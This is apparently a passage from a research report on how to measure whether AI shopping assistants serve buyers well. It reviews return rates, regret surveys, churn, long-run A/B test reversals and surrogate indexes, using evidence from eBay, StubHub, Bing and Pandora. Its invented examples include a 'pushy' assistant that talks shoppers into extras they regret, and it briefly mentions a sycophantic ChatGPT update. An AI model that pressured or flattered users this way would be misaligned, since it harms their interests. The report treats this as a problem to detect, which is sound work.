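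Shops often ask why a buyer is returning a product, which helps to separate parcels damaged in transit from products that didn't match their description. But where returns are free only for faulty goods, a buyer who has changed their mind has an incentive to report a fault. The AI field experiments described earlier, in which returns stayed flat or fell, avoid some of these problems through randomisation.

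### Regret surveys

A survey can reach buyers who kept something they disliked. The company can link each reply to an order and, if it has the record, to the advice that came before the order, but it still has to interpret the reply.

Buyers feel outcome regret when they wish they could undo a purchase even though the choice was sensible, as when a blender with an excellent repair record burns out its motor within a month. They feel decision regret when they think they chose badly, as when they buy a blender without checking its height and it doesn't fit under the kitchen cupboards. The distinction follows the psychologists Connolly and Zeelenberg, who argued in *Regret in Decision Making* (2002) that regret comes partly from comparing the outcome with the alternatives and partly from blaming oneself for a poor choice.

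The regret rate, the share of buyers who would undo the purchase knowing the outcome, includes both regret over a poor decision and regret over a bad outcome. Outcome regret matters less when a company compares two assistants across thousands of buyers. If 3% of blenders burn out whichever assistant recommends them, the failures raise both assistants' regret rates by about the same amount. Outcome regret matters much more when the company scores a single answer, because the assistant loses points for a good recommendation that happened to end badly.

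Asking only about the decision would not solve this. Buyers whom the assistant misled may not blame themselves, because their choice was reasonable given what it told them. They could then answer yes to "Did you make a sensible decision?" in the cases that matter most. A better survey would ask separately about the product, the choice and the advice.

Once people learn how something turned out, they also tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. The owner of the burnt-out blender may now remember that it looked flimsy. Buyers who think this way may report bad luck in the survey as a bad decision, and sometimes as bad advice.

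The wording of a survey question can more than double the measured rate of regret. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a survey of about 1,900 American adults about their phone use. More than half felt they used their phones too much, about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth, and only 19% thought their phones made their lives worse. Depending on which question it chose, a company could truthfully report a regret rate of 19% or of more than 50% for the same people. The questions measure different things, since someone can wish they used their phone less and still be glad to have it.

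Surveys about shopping have a similar problem. In a 2023 survey by Bankrate, a personal finance site, about two-thirds of the people who had bought something on impulse after seeing it on social media said they regretted at least one such purchase. The share of purchases they regretted could be much lower. If someone makes ten purchases and each has a 10% chance of disappointing them, the chance of at least one disappointment is about 65%. To compare assistants, a company would need to ask about a specific purchase.

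The best time to survey buyers also depends on the product. On the day a tent arrives, its owner can judge little beyond its colour. After a camping trip, they know whether it leaks. After two years, they may have forgotten what the assistant told them, and the tent may have worn out from normal use. A fixed delay of 30 days would therefore be too early for some buyers and too late for others.

Most buyers won't answer a regret survey, and those who do may be unusual. Suppose 100 of 1,000 buyers regret a purchase, a true rate of 10%. If 30% of them answer the survey, but only 10% of the other 900 do, the company receives 30 unhappy replies and 90 happy ones and calculates a regret rate of 25%. If instead the unhappy buyers have lost interest in the company and only 5% of them answer, it receives 5 unhappy replies and 90 happy ones and calculates a rate of about 5%. A larger survey would not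 help, because the error comes from who replies. The company could get closer to the true rate by paying a small random group enough that nearly all of them answer.

Even if every buyer answered a regret survey, the results would miss regret that depends on something the buyer never finds out. A person who pays $60 for headphones that another shop sells for $40 may be happy with them. User welfare, as defined here, depends on the buyer's informed judgement, and this buyer doesn't know about the lower price.

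### Churn and repeat custom

Churn and repeat custom are records of what people do, so they don't depend on survey answers. Churn is clear for a subscription because the customer cancels. An ordinary shop's customers don't cancel, so it has to choose a cut-off, such as 90 days without an order. A runner who buys one pair of shoes a year would then count as lost three months after each purchase.

Repeat custom also depends heavily on the product. Someone who buys an excellent mattress may not need another for ten years, but may be back within months to replace a poor one. Customers also leave because they move house, run short of money or find a cheaper shop. When people shop through an assistant, their repeat use of both the shop and the assistant needs tracking, because a shopper who receives a bad product may stop using one, both or neither, depending on whom they blame.

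On eBay, buyers seem to have blamed the whole marketplace for one seller's failings. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Nosko and Tadelis used eBay's records to study what happens after a poor purchase. Public ratings were little help, since the average seller's ratings were more than 99% positive and many dissatisfied buyers left no rating. Nosko and Tadelis therefore divided each seller's positive ratings by all of that seller's sales, so that sales without a rating counted against the seller. By this measure, the typical seller satisfied about two-thirds of buyers.

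For example, suppose two sellers have 100 sales each. The first has 80 positive ratings and 1 negative, and the second has 40 positive and none negative. The usual score ranks the second seller higher, with 100% against just under 99%. The first seller leads on the new score, by 80% to 40%.

Nosko and Tadelis found that people who bought from low-scoring sellers were less likely to buy anything on eBay again. This could have been because less committed shoppers choose worse sellers, so eBay ran a randomised experiment that ranked sellers with better scores higher in some users' search results. Those users were more likely to buy again. This is good evidence that repeat custom partly reflects the quality of purchases, and that a platform can increase it by steering people towards better sellers. Regret surveys could miss some dissatisfaction, because unhappy buyers on eBay often stayed silent.

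However, whether a single customer comes back is very weak evidence about the recommendation they received. Suppose 40% of customers never come back after a good recommendation and 42% never come back after a bad one. If one recommendation in ten is bad, learning that a particular customer has left raises the chance that theirs was bad from 10% to 10.4%. In the earlier example, a return raised it to 41%. A company that compared about 9,500 customers who received good recommendations with 9,500 who received bad ones would still have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point difference. It could therefore use churn to judge a version of an assistant.

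### When a worse deal doesn't drive buyers away

An experiment at StubHub, an event-ticket resale website, produced a less reassuring result. StubHub added a fee of about 15% to the ticket price, and until August 2015 it included this fee in the prices shoppers saw from the start. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment, in which StubHub showed a randomly chosen half of its American visitors prices without the fee until checkout. Several million people took part over about ten days.

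Visitors who saw the fee late spent almost 21% more than those who saw the full price from the start, and they were 14.1% more likely to buy at least once. Those who bought spent 5.4% more than buyers in the other group, mostly by choosing better seats. At checkout, visitors who had just discovered the fee were 45% less likely to complete the purchase, but so many more of them had reached checkout that total sales still rose. Fewer than a quarter went back to look for a cheaper ticket.

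Shoppers who saw the full price from the start bought fewer and cheaper tickets. Their choices are probably the better guide to what informed shoppers wanted. By that standard, showing the fee late led some people to spend more than they would have chosen to, although many got better seats in return.

Buyers who were shown the fee late were 3.3% less likely to leave over the next 12 months, whereas they should have been more likely to leave if churn were a reliable sign of bad purchases. Blake and colleagues advise caution here, because new customers also learn from a purchase that the site is reliable and delivers on time, which may bring them back whatever they think of the fee.

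There are other reasons not to read the result as approval of hidden fees. StubHub could not follow visitors who never logged in, so the comparison included only people who bought during the experiment. It left out anyone who was put off by the fee at checkout and didn't buy. The two groups of buyers also differed, because showing the fee late had led some people to buy who otherwise would not have. Among everyone who had already been logged in before the experiment, whether or not they bought, the difference shrank to 0.65% and was no longer statistically significant.

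StubHub also switched the whole site to showing fees late in the purchase on 1 September, just after the experiment ended. Both groups therefore faced the same hidden fees for nearly all of the 12 months, and differed only in which prices they had seen in late August. Customers used to seeing full prices upfront may have disliked the change, which would make the other group look loyal by comparison. The experiment doesn't show how a year of hidden fees would affect loyalty compared with a year of full prices shown upfront.

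Still, the churn data showed no detectable harm from a practice that raised spending by a fifth. Customers also don't seem to have learned to protect themselves. Among visitors with at least ten previous visits, showing the fee late still raised spending by 15%. In the three months after the switch, buyers who had already seen the fee appear late spent about as much as those seeing it for the first time.

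The eBay and StubHub results are compatible. A bad seller on eBay might send the wrong item or nothing, and the buyer would notice. A StubHub buyer got a real seat at a real event. To recognise the loss, the buyer would have had to imagine which ticket they would have picked if they had seen the full price earlier. Churn seems better at detecting failures that customers notice than losses they could see only by comparing their purchase with a choice they never made.

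### Why people stay with something they would like to use less

Customers may also notice a problem and stay anyway. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of a person whose impulses and considered wishes conflict. In their opening example, a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps may love crisps, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. A host who judges only by how much the guest eats will refill the bowl either way.

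In the model, a user looks at one item after another on a platform, such as posts or videos. The user's deliberate side gets an average value *v* from each item for as long as it remains interested, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive side responds to each item too, and with probability *p* it pulls the user on to the next one before the deliberate side can decide whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's moreishness. The average visit then has this length and this net value to the deliberate side:

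items per visit = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted. The second covers the items they looked at after they had had enough, which give them nothing and each reduce the net value by *W*. The user's deliberate side decides whether to visit, and stays away if the net value would be negative.

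For example, suppose each item is worth 1.8 and costs 1, and *q* is 0.8, so the user wants five items on average.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Net value to the user | Does the user visit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 9 | 0 | Only just |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 (a visit would be worth −1.7) | No |

As the content becomes more moreish, visits get longer and the user gets less out of them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. If the content becomes any more moreish, the user quits "cold turkey". A platform that measured only visit length would see it rise steadily until the user suddenly left. In the model, this happens even though the platform wants to make its users happy, because it takes what they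 do as evidence of what they want.

The same numbers show why churn is a blunt measure of welfare. Between the first row and the fourth, the user loses the platform's entire benefit but keeps visiting, so churn doesn't register the loss until the benefit is gone. Staying shows, at most, that a customer is better off with the service than without it.

This applies to shopping as well. Suppose an assistant gives someone advice worth $30 a month but also talks them into $20 worth of extras that they later regret. They are still $10 better off than without it, so they have good reason to keep it. They would be $30 better off with an assistant that gave the same advice without the extras, but if nobody offers one, you can't tell from their loyalty that they are missing out on $20.

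Engagement can be a good sign in this model. If the more moreish items are also more valuable, the user's welfare can at first rise with the length of visits and then fall. With no moreishness, longer visits can mean better content. The platform can't tell from the length of visits alone which of these cases it is seeing.

### Measuring unwanted use

*Digital addiction* measured this kind of conflict in a field experiment. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They then tested two interventions over about three months.

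One tested for habit by paying some participants, for three weeks, $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less on the apps than the control group. Using the apps less had apparently weakened the habit.

The other tested for self-control problems. Some participants could set daily limits on their own apps, which took effect the next day and blocked an app once its time ran out. Without being paid to, 89% used the limits, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. Someone who wanted to spend all the time they spent on Instagram would have no reason to pay for a limit. However, the researchers helped participants set limits that matched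 their stated ideals, and they think simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A company might count both groups as loyal daily users from its retention figures.

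The researchers do not conclude that social media makes people worse off overall. They put the cost of the unwanted use at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. They also cite estimates of the benefit of individual platforms, which range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. Most users may therefore be like those in the middle rows of the table above, who are better off with the platform than without it but would be better off still if they used it less. The paid group's overall well-being score rose by only 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, and the smaller rise from the limits was not statistically significant.

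Retention is an even weaker measure of welfare if users underestimate how much time they will waste. In the mathematical model, they foresee this and stay away if a visit isn't worth it. But *Digital Addiction* (2021), the original paper on the experiment, reports evidence that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay too little attention to how habits form. Someone who expects to waste ten minutes but wastes an hour may keep returning to a service that leaves them worse off than they would be without it.

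This result may not fully carry over to shopping. The participants were not a representative sample. Scrolling also costs no money, whereas a regretted purchase appears on a bank statement, so shoppers may notice their mistakes sooner. But the experiment does show that a large share of people's regular use of a service can be use they would prefer to do without.

### The purchase that never happened

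All four signals come from people who bought something. A shopper whom the assistant talked out of a good purchase has nothing to return, gets no survey about the order and probably won't stop using the assistant, since nothing visibly went wrong. StubHub's researchers had a similar problem, because they could follow buyers for a year but lost track of most people who left without buying.

The invented jacket from the previous section shows how misleading this can be. The jacket suited 500 of the 1,000 shoppers. The assistant that informed people sold it to 90 shoppers it suited and 25 it didn't, so 22% of its sales were bad. A more timid assistant might dwell on every possible drawback and sell the jacket to 45 shoppers it suits and 5 it doesn't, so only 10% of its sales would be bad. It would have lower return and regret rates, and its customers would probably be more pleased on average.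 Compared with the first assistant, though, it would have prevented 20 bad purchases but also 45 good ones.

Counting satisfied buyers instead of taking a percentage would reveal a shortfall, because the informing assistant has 90 and the timid one has 45. The count would not show which non-buyers had lost out. After the timid assistant's advice, 950 people leave without a jacket. The jacket would have suited 455 of them, and the other 495 were right not to buy it. For everyone in both groups, the company's records show a conversation and no order.

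People can also regret not buying something. Rosenzweig and Gilovich, in *Buyer's Remorse or Missed Opportunity?* (2012), found that regrets about material goods tended to concern things people had bought, while regrets about experiences tended to concern chances they had passed up. An assistant that talks someone out of a concert or a trip may therefore cause more lasting regret than one that talks them out of a jacket. To find such cases, a company would have to survey a random sample of everyone who asked for advice, including those who bought nothing. Even that survey could miss some bad advice, because a shopper who never wore the jacket may not know that it would have suited them.

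## How often does a short-run gain turn into a long-run loss?

Customers take weeks to return products and months to buy again, but most internet companies test a change for two weeks or less before deciding whether to launch it. If early and late results nearly always agreed, companies would gain little by waiting. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) describes what people who run these tests have learned about the question. The paper grew out of a daylong workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Its motivating example is a company that changes how it ranks content, tracks clicks and return visits for seven days, and wants to know how many people will use the product daily six months later.

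The participants largely agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. A change that helps in the first week usually still helps in the sixth month, though perhaps by a different amount. They named three exceptions: changes to the quality or relevance of content, "hyper-monetisation" in games (taking more money from players until some of them leave), and pricing. Nearly all the public examples they cited concern quality, and one concerns pricing. None concerns games, so the games exception rests on the participants' own experience.

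Training an assistant on sales could involve all three exceptions. It changes the quality of answers in order to earn more from each conversation, and a model that bargains can also change what people pay. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, most of which presumably test much milder changes. A low rate of reversals across all of them is therefore only weak reassurance about an assistant trained on sales.

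### How Google measured what users learn

People who keep seeing useless ads gradually stop looking at them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. If the ads are good, people become more willing to click. To measure these changes, Google had to separate two effects of showing more ads. Clicks rise at once, but over the following months each user can become less willing to click. The slow effect is usually much smaller, and seasons and system changes move the immediate effect enough to hide it. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) report in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that statistical adjustment could not solve this problem, so Google changed the design of its experiments.

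In one design, Google showed one group of users the new version and another group the old version, usually for about three months. It then showed both groups the same version, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what they had experienced earlier. This worked well, but Google couldn't learn anything until the treatment ended.

A second design gave daily results. Each day, Google picked a new random set of users from those on the old version and showed them the new version for that day only. These users saw the same kind of page as people who had been on the new version for months, so a difference in clicking between the two groups reflected their past exposure. Suppose that on day 60, people on the old version click 10 ads per 100 searches, the one-day group clicks 11 and the long-exposed group clicks 9.7. The new version's immediate effect is a 10% gain, but two months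 of exposure have cut clicking by 12%, so the long-exposed group clicks 3% less than people on the old version.

Google tracked how users' willingness to click on ads changed after each of ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. It shifted quickly at first and then levelled off, and it could rise or fall. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute the direction of the shift to the quality of the ads users had already seen or clicked, including the quality of the pages those ads led to.

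Because of these results, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked on Google's search ads, say the mobile cut was good for both users and the business, though they give no revenue figures. The auction change is a useful precedent for assistants because Google began to rank ads partly by what happened after the click.

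### When worse search results looked like success

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that made Bing show very poor results to users in an experiment. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the ads looked more relevant beside the bad results. Something similar could happen with an assistant that shows ads below its answers, since a less helpful answer would give users more reason to click.

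Kohavi and colleagues did not measure a long-run loss from this bug, but they reasoned that customers would gradually switch to competitors, as they do when a shop raises its prices. They recommended judging experiments mainly by sessions per user, a measure of how often people come back to search, because satisfied users should return more often.

Microsoft also made its search results worse on purpose. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day experiment in early 2011 with 2.2 million users, about half of whom got an older, inferior ranking algorithm. When these users searched for "yahoo email", for example, the top results were Yahoo's homepage, a how-to article and a Wikipedia page.

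Distinct queries per session rose by more than 2% on the first day. Sessions per user also rose for three days, but the rise was not statistically significant. They then began to fall, and the fall took almost two weeks to become significant. Song and colleagues advise experimenters "not to celebrate too early".

One early measure, the share of successful queries, did fall as soon as the results got worse. A query counted as successful if the user clicked a result and stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds. A longer test would have shown that the rise in queries was misleading, but so would a better short-run measure. The developer of a shopping assistant would face the same choice of measure, because ten questions before a purchase may mean that the shopper is interested or that the answers are confusing.

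Across all users, the harm was small. People shown the worse results searched on an average of 4.500 days, compared with 4.515 in the control group, and were no more likely to abandon Bing. Most people click only the top few results, and for many queries those had not changed. The effect was much larger for people who made queries whose results had been badly degraded. Song and colleagues identified about 5,000 users in each group who first made one of these queries after the third week. Afterward, those shown the worse results had about 5% fewer sessions for a few days, and about 20% fewer at the worst point.

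These users also began to trust Bing with fewer of their harder questions. The share of their searches that just looked for a known site, such as "facebook", rose from about 42% to 52%. Counting churn would have missed this, because the users were still using Bing.

The damage continued after its cause was removed. Kohavi and colleagues describe a 47-day experiment, probably the same one, whose effect on sessions took about three weeks to fade after it ended. Users who had a very bad experience because of another bug had not fully recovered three months later. A developer that fixed a pushy assistant might therefore see weak repeat business for some time and wrongly blame the new version.

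### Quality changes at Facebook and YouTube

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) came from an earlier industry workshop. That paper and the one by Sigerson and colleagues describe three more experiments in which the effect changed direction.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group | After one month, the number of posts viewed was up by about 0.4% | After two years, these users were less active overall |
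| Facebook sent people only the notifications it judged relevant | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5% | By three months, watch time had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group |

In two of the three cases, the company improved quality and at first appeared to lose from it. A team that rejected every change that had negative results after three weeks would have dropped both improvements. YouTube saw a similar pattern in 2012, when it began ranking videos by watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell in the short term, and retention later rose.

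The evidence for these cases is weaker than for Google's or Bing's. The Facebook filter results come from a leaked internal document and a journalist's book, the YouTube result from an executive quoted in another book, and the notification result from Facebook's own blog. The early effects were also tiny, and without margins of error it is hard to tell how certain each reversal is.

### Twenty-one months of radio ads

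Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran one of the largest long-term experiments on advertising. It divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups and kept each group at a fixed level of ads for 21 months (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). The group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest.

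Pandora listeners who heard more ads listened less, and the gap kept growing. The long-run effect was three times what one would have estimated from a month-long test. According to Sigerson and colleagues, effects after one year could be more than double those at two months. Some listeners also switched to a paid subscription without ads, which partly made up for Pandora's loss. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, which changed the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. Subscriptions settled at their new level in under six months, but listening took more than a year. A company that stopped the experiment at six months would have counted the full gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

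At Pandora, more ads reduced listening from the start, so the effect on listening never changed sign. But an effect that grows without changing sign can still turn a short-run gain into a long-run loss. Suppose a station plays 20% more ads per hour, and listening falls by 6% in the first month and eventually by 18%. The total number of ads heard is at first 13% higher than before (1.20 × 0.94 = 1.13) and ends up nearly 2% lower (1.20 × 0.82 = 0.98). This would count as a reversal in a study of ad sales but only as a growing effect in a study of listening.

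### Why effects change over time

Learning and lost trust made the effects at Google, Bing and Pandora grow over time. Novelty effects shrink instead, because people try something new and then lose interest. When Pinterest, an image-sharing site, introduced badges, the number of people using it each day rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%, though the change was still worth making. Shoppers might similarly respond to an assistant's "only two left" message the first few times and then learn to ignore it.

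Some of the sales an assistant produces would have happened later anyway. If it persuades someone to buy a coat in September instead of October, a two-week test would show an extra sale, but the year's total would be the same.

Timing can also reverse the result of a pricing test. Airbnb, the holiday-rental site, found that this could happen in its short experiments because guests book at different times before their stay. Suppose a host would normally rent out three August nights in May and six more later, all at $100, for a total of $900. A new pricing system offers the nights at $80 in May, and guests book six, then book the other three later at $100. The host earns $480 instead of $300 in May, but only $780 instead of $900 by the end of August.

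The workshop participants estimated that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to have half its final effect on daily use. In the invented shopping example, pushy assistant B sold 100 items a month and plain assistant A sold 80. Suppose B's users lose trust at a similar pace, until they consult it 30% less often, with half of that drop in the first month.

| Time since launch | B's monthly sales rate | A's monthly sales rate |
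|---|---|---|
| Launch | 100 | 80 |
| Two weeks | 92 | 80 |
| One month | 85 | 80 |
| Two months | 78 | 80 |
| Three months | 74 | 80 |

B falls behind in the seventh week, long after a typical test would have ended. If its users eventually consulted it only 15% less often, its sales would level off at 85 and never fall below A's, so a company that tracked only orders would never see a reversal. But if B's customers still returned 30% of what they bought, they would keep only about 60 items a month, compared with 76 for A's customers.

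### How far to trust the claim that reversals are rare

Microsoft's experience supports the workshop's view. Kohavi and colleagues looked for an experiment in which novelty, or users' need for time to adjust, had reversed a statistically significant result and made it significant in the opposite direction. They found none. More often, good effects got better and bad ones got worse. The fall in sessions at Bing was not such a reversal, because the earlier rise was never significant.

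Many apparent reversals are also noise. Kohavi and colleagues show a test in which both groups saw the same page, yet the measured difference climbed steadily towards zero over the first four days, as if users were warming to a new feature. A three-week test has 21 times as much data as its first day, so its margin of error is about 4.6 times narrower. Even if a change does nothing, the first day's result has a 67% chance of being further from zero than the three-week margin of error.

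Optimising for immediate reactions often increases long-run use too. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that people use a platform more when it ranks posts by predicted clicks, comments and similar reactions than when it shows the newest first. When Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed, they spent 3% less time on the site after ten days, and their use was still falling when the experiment ended. In a 2020 test, time on Facebook fell by 20% on average over three months.

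A company can also raise revenue without obvious harm to users. *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on online experiments, describes a new layout for ad titles on Bing that raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience. Participants in the 2026 workshop thought that published cases make reversals look more common than they are, because a reversal makes a better story.

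But companies may also miss reversals. Teams usually stop an experiment that is going badly, and Kohavi and colleagues recommend this when a result is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. This saves time, but nobody finds out which of those changes would have recovered, as YouTube's did. When a result is good, the company normally launches the change to everyone. Unless it keeps a long-run holdout (a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version for months or years), it has no comparison group to show whether the gain later becomes a loss.

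Even a longer test may miss a real reversal. Kohavi and colleagues found that running an experiment longer did not narrow the margin of error on the percentage change in sessions per user, the measure Bing relied on. The largest comparison of early and late results that Sigerson and colleagues cite covered 200 tests at Netflix but stopped at two months. At Pandora, the effects at two months were less than half their eventual size. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time.

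The general claim is probably right for ordinary product changes, though nobody can reliably estimate what percentage of effects reverse. Even if only 1% did, a platform that ran 10,000 experiments a year would have 100 reversals. The rate is probably higher for changes to quality and monetisation, but the public cases are too few and too unevenly chosen to show how much higher.

### Users can lose without a reversal, and the reverse

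The long-run outcomes discussed at the workshop, such as daily use and revenue, matter to a business but can move differently from user welfare. This seems to have happened when StubHub hid its fees, as spending rose and later churn did not detectably increase.

A nine-year experiment at Facebook found that ads reduced the time people spent there without clearly changing how much they valued it. Since 2013 the company has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5% of its users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 53,166 people with and without ads in 13 countries. It offered each person between $5 and $100, or the local equivalent, to give up Facebook for a month, and a small share of the choices were carried out. The median person without ads wanted $31.95 and the median person with ads wanted $31.04, a difference that could easily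 be chance. Yet people with ads had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey. A company that measured welfare by time spent would have concluded that ads did considerable harm.

Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, at the time. The survey reached only people who still used Facebook, so it would have missed anyone ads had driven away. It measured what Facebook was worth to people, not whether they regretted anything they had bought through an ad.

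### What carries over to assistants

Nearly all of this evidence comes from search engines, media services and social networks. Sigerson and colleagues mention chatbots only briefly, noting that a similar problem may arise when a developer changes the model or its standing instructions.

The closest evidence on assistants falls short of a long-run experiment. Fang and colleagues tracked product returns for up to a year after their shopping-chatbot experiment. Those data show how individual purchases turned out, but not how people's trust changed over a year of advice. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic ChatGPT update after three days, too soon for a long-run experiment.

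Users may lose trust in an assistant more slowly than in a search engine, because they notice a wrong search result at once but may never realize that a blender the assistant recommended was overpriced. A company could then wait a year and see no drop in repeat business.

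## How does a surrogate index predict a long-run effect from early data?

A company that changes its assistant every few weeks can't wait a year to judge each version. But it may have years of records showing what past customers did in their first weeks and how often they came back. A surrogate index uses such records to predict a new experiment's long-run effect from its early results. Athey, Chetty and colleagues set out the method in *The Surrogate Index* (2025), earlier versions of which had circulated for years.

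### Building the index

The method combines two sets of data. The historical data contain each past customer's early behaviour and long-run outcome. The experiment's data contain each new customer's early behaviour and the version they used, but not their long-run outcome, which hasn't happened yet. Early behaviour appears in both sets, so it can link them.

Suppose the long-run outcome is the number of repeat orders a shopper places over the following year. The company first uses the historical data to estimate this quantity:

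h(*s*, *x*) = average repeat orders among past shoppers with early measures *s* and traits *x*

The early measures might include whether the shopper bought something, returned it or visited again in the second week. The traits are facts that the assistant can't change, such as how often the shopper had ordered before. If there are only a few combinations of measures and traits, h can be a table of averages, but with many the company would fit a regression or another statistical model.

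The company then works out h for everyone in the new experiment and compares the two groups:

estimated effect = average h under the new version − average h under the old version

When h is a weighted sum, the predicted long-run effect is the sum of the new version's effects on the early measures, each multiplied by that measure's weight. The weights come from the historical data. Without them, a team whose test raised sales but lowered second-week visits would have to argue about which change mattered more.

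### What has to be true

The estimate is right on average if three assumptions hold.

The first assumption is that shoppers are randomly assigned to the two versions. It fails if the versions go to different kinds of shoppers, such as when only regular customers get the new assistant. A properly run experiment meets the assumption by design.

The surrogacy assumption is that the new version affects the long-run outcome only through the early measures in the index. If two shoppers have the same early measures and traits, knowing which assistant each one used should not help predict who will order more. The assumption fails if the assistant has side effects that the measures miss, as when a shopper buys a coat and keeps it but resents the pressure and never comes back. It also fails if unmeasured differences between people, such as loyalty, affect both early purchases and later ones. Loyal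 customers buy more now and will come back anyway. If a pushy assistant gets less loyal people to buy, its buyers will return less often than past buyers did, even if the assistant did nothing to put them off.

The comparability assumption is that the early measures predict the outcome in the new experiment as they did in the historical data. It would fail if a cheaper rival had since opened and satisfied buyers came back less often as a result. The historical data must also include people like those in the experiment. If no past shopper bought five items at once, the company has no basis for predicting what such a shopper will do next.

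The assumptions justify the calculation one step at a time:

1. The average number of repeat orders under the new version equals the average of what one would expect for each of its shoppers, given their early measures, their traits and the version they used. This is always true.
2. Under the surrogacy assumption, the version can be left out of that expectation.
3. Under the comparability assumption, the expectation that remains is h, which the company already has from its historical data.
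4. The same steps apply to the old version, and random assignment means that the difference between the two averages is the effect of the change.

Athey and colleagues prove that no pattern in the two data sets could contradict these assumptions taken together, because the experiment lacks the long-run outcome. A company can still partly check them by treating third-month orders as the long-run outcome and testing whether an index built from first-month data predicts the experiment's effect on those orders.

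Many of the industry experts whose views Sigerson and colleagues collected doubted that the assumptions held for their own platforms. For example, people with more free time use a media service more both this week and next year, so the historical link between early and later use partly reflects free time. A change that raises early use doesn't give people more free time, so later use may rise less than that link predicts.

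### Where the idea comes from

Medical researchers faced this problem long before internet companies did. A cancer trial may need years to show whether a drug saves lives, but doctors can measure tumour size within months. Ross Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) proposed "a rather restrictive criterion" for calling such a measure a surrogate. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The surrogacy assumption is a formal version of this criterion.

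Athey and colleagues added the second data set and combined several measures into one prediction. They also named the comparability assumption, which earlier work had used implicitly. In medicine, the guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* now describes Prentice's criteria as "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

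### How the index can pick the wrong assistant

The two invented assistants from the start of the report show what happens when the surrogacy assumption fails. Each served 1,000 shoppers. Plain assistant A made 80 sales and had 4 returns, while pushy assistant B made 100 sales and had 30 returns. Suppose that over the next year, shoppers who kept the item place 2.1 repeat orders on average, those who returned it place 0.1, and those who bought nothing place 0.5.

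In the historical data, 5% of buyers returned their purchase, so the average buyer placed 0.95 × 2.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 2.0 repeat orders. If purchase is the only measure in the index, h is 2.0 for every buyer and 0.5 for everyone else. The predicted number of repeat orders per shopper is then:

A: 0.08 × 2.0 + 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.62

B: 0.10 × 2.0 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.65

The true numbers depend on who kept the item:

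A: 0.076 × 2.1 + 0.004 × 0.1 + 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.62

B: 0.070 × 2.1 + 0.030 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.60

For every 1,000 shoppers, the company expects B to bring in 30 more repeat orders than A, but B brings in 20 fewer. The prediction for A is correct because 5% of its buyers return their purchases, just as past buyers did. But 30% of B's buyers return theirs, so B's buyers place an average of only 1.5 repeat orders each instead of the predicted 2.0.

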